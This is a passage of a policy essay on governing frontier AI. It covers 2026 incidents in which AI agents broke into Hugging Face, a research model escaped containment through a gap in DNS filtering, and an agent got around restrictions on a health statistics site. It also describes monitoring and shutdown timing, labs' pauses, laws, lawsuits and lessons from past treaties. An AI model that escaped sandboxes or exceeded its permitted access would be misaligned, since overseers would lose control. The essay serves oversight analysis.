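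That month, OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, so it probably needed revision. But outsiders have less reason to trust limits that a company rewrites once it reaches them.

### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

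OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI used the time to isolate code written by its models and to cut risky work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

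The new controls partly failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It then contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Staff had 30 minutes under the August procedure, a fifth of that time.

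OpenAI's safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October after 11 days, but that OpenAI had decided not to continue training the model that escaped.

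The second pause led to stronger controls. OpenAI moved frontier training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The company also built a central system for stopping models, which it describes in *Control Room*. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the models if the system itself fails.

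This fixes the fault that let the September run continue, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff need another 30 to assess it, an agent can still act for an hour. KQED reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions within hours, which would be more than 1,700 an hour even if the attack lasted ten hours.

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. A pause that long had probably begun before the August statement, which would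 mean Anthropic compared itself favourably with OpenAI without disclosing that some of its own training was stopped.

These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and computing power without a legal order. Fines probably don't explain the pauses, since leaving even $10 million of chip time unused for two weeks would cost ten times California's maximum fine for one violation. The engineers needed time to make repairs, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look careful.

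Amodei also thinks companies adopt each other's precautions because they compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but competition for staff could plausibly encourage caution even where competition for customers discourages it.

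Pausing after an accident is still a poor substitute for pausing in time to prevent it. Each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

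Some employees who left that autumn were much more critical. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

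Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw. People who resign in protest aren't representative of all staff, but those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. The newsletter also quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who stayed. He judged current models low-risk but put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

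### What the first laws have changed

The new laws have changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework applies to models released to the public. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight, although OpenAI's worst known accident happened during an internal evaluation.

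Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first public accusation that a company had broken the law, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Because SB 53 holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, it may discourage them from restoring the pause promises they have weakened.

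The law has done less to make accidents public. KQED found that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The reports that companies do file go to a state office, not to the public. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on the Australian authorities' health statistics site in June, and the authorities did not learn of it until September.

At the time of KQED's report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other companies may have had none, or may have had some and not disclosed them. As long as disclosure is mostly voluntary, the companies that disclose most will look the most dangerous, which gives the others a reason to disclose less.

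The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only since August 2026. Companies prepared compliance documents before then, so the prospect of enforcement has had some effect. But four months is too short to tell whether orders and fines change how companies train models.

California has gone furthest in taking a frontier developer to court. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco, alleging public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or rights of the public (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

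In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

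No court has yet decided whether any of this is true. In its published response, OpenAI presents the break-in as a lesson in how to contain and monitor more capable models. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That concession supports Bonta's claim that oversight was inadequate, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly took the risk.

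The dispute over subpoenas matters for future rules whoever wins the case. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). If Bonta is right, a state with the legal power to demand records was still waiting for them four months after the break-in. An inspector with a legal right to work inside the company could have seen many of them immediately.

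### When the US government ordered a halt

A government can act much faster than a court. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models remained unavailable for several weeks.

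The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The order did not bar American customers, but they lost access because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality.

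The episode shows that a government can take a widely used model offline within hours if one company in its jurisdiction runs it. The same order could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. It also did not forbid American staff to keep training and testing the two models.

An order that restricts customers' access to a model can miss the greater danger inside the laboratory. Nolan reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 that summer and divide it into restricted tiers. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from inside OpenAI's own research network, where limits on customers made no difference.

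The June order is also a warning about arbitrary power. The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told it. But because the government did not publish its reasons, outsiders could not judge who was right, and other developers could not tell what they needed to fix.

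Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It obeyed the order while disputing it. This is some of the best evidence that a frontier developer will comply with a binding order it thinks is wrong, at least when its own national government issues the order.

### The enforcement record to look for

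Outsiders can confirm more in some cases than in others. Customers can see when a company withdraws a model, but a pause in training leaves little trace outside the company.

| Case | What the company did | Main evidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | Twelve companies published frameworks | The frameworks | The wording, but not whether staff follow it |
| OpenAI's August pause | Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks | OpenAI's statement | METR investigated the break-in that led to it |
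| Anthropic's summer pause | Stopped training unreleased models for several weeks | Anthropic's statement | Anthropic asked METR to review the incidents that led to it |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI's incident report | OpenAI's account of the fault and the repairs |
| Order against Anthropic | Disabled two models for all customers | Anthropic's statement and a US official's confirmation | Customers lost access |

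To confirm that a company's chips were idle after an accident, an outside assessor would need to see the company's computing records, because an investigation of the accident doesn't confirm this. Embedded evaluators might see those records.

Regulators could measure how honestly a company reports incidents by having embedded evaluators look for them independently and comparing the two lists. Suppose the company reports 30 incidents, the evaluators find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The company reported 60% of the incidents the evaluators found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50. The real number might be higher, because incidents that staff hide from the regulator are probably harder for evaluators to find too.

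New York's RAISE Act will offer a chance to see how a deadline affects reporting when its 72-hour rule takes effect in January. A rise in reports could mean either more accidents or more honesty. Better measures would be the share of independently discovered incidents that companies had already reported and how quickly they had reported them.

The strongest evidence that the law can make AI companies stop before an accident would be a regulator halting a training run. The company would have to stop while a rival was close behind, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had. So far, companies have stopped only after something went wrong, so several such cases would be needed. They should include developers that have volunteered little about their failures, because OpenAI and Anthropic may be unusually willing to cooperate.

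The regulator would also have to publish its reasons, apply the same standard to competitors and let the company appeal. If courts sometimes overturned orders because the technical evidence was weak, and the regulator complied, that would be a good sign that its power to halt a model had limits.

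## What earlier treaties on dangerous technology achieved

No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so the best evidence on what one might achieve comes from treaties on other subjects. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records for studies that had measured the effects of treaties. They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. On average, they found no clear benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security.

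The search found 224 studies, but only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. These covered 53 treaties, Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. A government could sign a declaration on human control of AI for the same reason.

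Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If this holds for AI, inspections would achieve little unless the violations they found led to penalties.

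These comparisons have serious limits. Countries choose which treaties to join, and those that join may already have planned to do what the treaty asks. If one in 20 of a treaty's members wanted a forbidden weapon, compared with one in four of the countries that stayed out, members would be less likely to build it even if the treaty had changed no country's plans. Enforcement may look effective for a similar reason if governments accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to keep. The average effect across treaties can also be small even if one treaty was a great success, and a treaty may show no clear effect because nobody has studied it well.

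The review also covers only treaties among three or more countries. That excludes the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and forbids all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to work toward disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

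In *The President's News Conference* (1963), John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them in 1963. Nine have them today, and they hold an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

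It is harder to tell how much of this the treaty achieved. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14% chance. They couldn't observe secret intentions, but any factor they missed would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. The treaty therefore probably did restrain some countries.

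Inspectors who check only what a country declares can miss a nuclear weapons program, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 is enough for a weapon. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Iraq may have been less than a year from a nuclear test. The IAEA then also began to look for undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved a protocol giving inspectors wider access. More than 130 countries have since accepted the protocol, but the agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

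Inspectors in North Korea gave other governments 13 years' warning, but those governments could not make the country comply or stop it from testing a nuclear weapon. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but let inspections begin only in 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors soon found that it had under-reported its nuclear activity, including fuel reprocessing, NK News reports. From 1993 it denied them the access they needed to verify its declaration, the IAEA (2002) told its board. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, after which the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, according to the International Peace Institute (2010).

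The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within a month if a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by November the agency had not verified anything at the damaged sites. Some proposals would enforce AI limits by sabotage or bombing, and an attack on a data centre might likewise leave inspectors knowing less about where the chips and model weights were.

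### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it doesn't set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

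Governments later spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers have the same two worries about inspections.

The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention has held up better than compliance with it. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, however they are made. None of the main treaties in this field mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally read them as covering new technology, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A ban based on purpose doesn't go out of date, but inspectors can't easily check what someone intends. A compute threshold for AI is easier to check, but it goes out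 of date as the technology changes.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched members destroy all 72,304 tonnes of their declared chemical weapons. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline.

Undeclared weapons were a bigger problem. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks in 2017 and 2018. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was still calling for help to destroy Syria's remaining weapons.

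The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member did so. Governments may fear that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the other member would demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty that relied on such demands could have the same problem.

### The ozone layer

The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* (2022) traces the agreement to the 1985 report of an ozone hole over Antarctica, two years before the treaty. Members have since phased out about 98% of these substances. Most environmental treaties have done much worse. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*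 describes a pattern of many meetings that achieve little, and notes that talks on plastics collapsed for a second time in August 2025.

Several features helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost markets. *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* (Chemnick, 2022) explains that all 197 members now face penalties for violations and that richer countries help poorer ones pay for the change. Chemical companies could also develop and sell substitutes for the products they had to give up.

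Members could also tighten the limits quickly. The original protocol required only that CFC production be halved over about a decade. As the science and the substitutes improved, members moved to a complete phase-out. They can strengthen limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a decision that binds everyone, without each country ratifying a new text.

Even so, some producers cheated. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began rising again after 2012. Scientists used air samples to detect the increase, reported it in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The scientists could discover the violation without access to any factory because the gas mixes into the air everywhere.

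### How the cases compare with AI

The entries on visibility, civilian value and technical change are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Moderate: large plants, but Iraq and Syria hid some | Very low: looks like medical research | Low for production, higher for large stockpiles | High: shows up in the air | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
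| Capable parties | Dozens of states | Most states with a drug industry | Most states with a chemical industry | Mostly a few large producers | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, but more as costs fall |
| Civilian value | High for nuclear power | High for biology, none for the weapons | High for chemicals, none for the weapons | High, until substitutes arrived | Very high for the models themselves |
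| Substitutes | Protection by an ally | Other weapons | Other weapons | Replacement chemicals | Smaller or specialised models, for some uses |
| Time to negotiate | Much of the 1960s | About 3 years | About 12 years | About 2 years after the ozone hole report | No talks on a capability limit yet |
| Technical change | Slow | Slow in 1972, fast now | Slow | Slow | Very fast |

AI resembles ozone-depleting chemicals in that only a few producers matter, and biological weapons in that permitted work is hard to tell from forbidden work. None of the technologies covered by the earlier treaties comes close to AI in civilian value. A country loses no medicines by giving up anthrax bombs, but the model that a developer must hold back might also be its best product and research tool.

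### Whether a crisis would bring fast agreement

Baker and colleagues argue that a severe enough threat can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following August, the two countries had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. More than 90 governments had signed the treaty by 12 September, when Kennedy urged the Senate to approve it.

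The crisis probably helped, but talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. In March 1963 Kennedy said that the Soviets had accepted inspections in principle and that the two sides were arguing over whether there should be seven or three. They reached agreement by leaving out the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, which would have required those inspections. Each country carried out more tests after the August treaty than it had before.

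The NPT, which did need inspectors, took much longer. Governments negotiated it over the 1960s and signed it in 1968, according to Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015). CSIS also attributes the superpowers' cooperation on it to China's surprise nuclear test in 1964 rather than to the Cuban missile crisis. The history suggests that governments can agree on rules quickly after a scare if they already know how to check compliance, but take years when the rules need new inspections.

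Goldstein quotes Anthropic's objection that inspection regimes like the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took decades to build, but this is only partly right. Talks began in 1981, the two sides signed in 1987, and inspectors started work within weeks of the treaty taking effect in June 1988. By 1991 they had confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles. The groundwork, including spy satellites and experience of earlier agreements, did take decades. AI has very little of that groundwork, because most of the technical methods for checking what chips compute are still being researched.

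Technical change makes any delay in reaching an agreement more harmful for AI. A compute limit that was strict when talks began could be almost meaningless by the time governments signed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall almost fourfold in the nine months between the Cuban crisis and the test ban. Over the nearly six years between the crisis and the signing of the NPT, it would fall more than 20,000-fold, though that rate may not last.

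The best response is to do the slow work before a crisis. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for leaders to adopt quickly when they decide to act, and their draft agreement is an attempt to provide them. The July 2026 break-in was a poor test of whether fear would be enough, because it alarmed governments but killed nobody.

### Which lessons carry over

An AI treaty could sensibly start with the few countries that matter most, as the Montreal Protocol did. The treaty review also found weaker effects when more countries negotiated, perhaps because each extra government asks for concessions. A small group can update limits more easily. NPT members review their treaty by consensus. In 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, this time because of a dispute between the United States and Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference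 Stymied by Disputes* (2026). If one country could block every change to an AI limit, the limit would soon be out of date. Montreal's method of tightening existing limits would suit AI much better.

A treaty should set its penalties for cheating and leaving before any member does either. North Korea kept its reactors and fuel when it left the NPT. MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing member to give up its large chip clusters first, to prevent the equivalent with AI. Iraq's secret nuclear program is a reason to look for undeclared chips from the start rather than wait for a scandal to reveal them.

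Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because the amount of material they look for stays much the same. The IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium as its benchmark for decades, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. The IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion within a month would also be too slow for AI, since a forbidden training run might take only a day or two.

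The NPT could also fail in a few countries and still be worth having. Four states outside the treaty have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. An AI treaty with four such failures would not work if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe. But for rules meant to reduce ordinary accidents and misuse, a record like the NPT's would be very good.

The NPT also mostly restrains countries that don't have the weapon, while a limit on frontier models would have to restrain the leading countries. The INF Treaty shows that rival powers can accept limits and let each other's inspectors in. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. But the two sides gave up fairly little under the treaty, because they had other missiles that could reach the same targets, whereas the United States and China would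 be limiting a technology that each expects to determine which of them leads.
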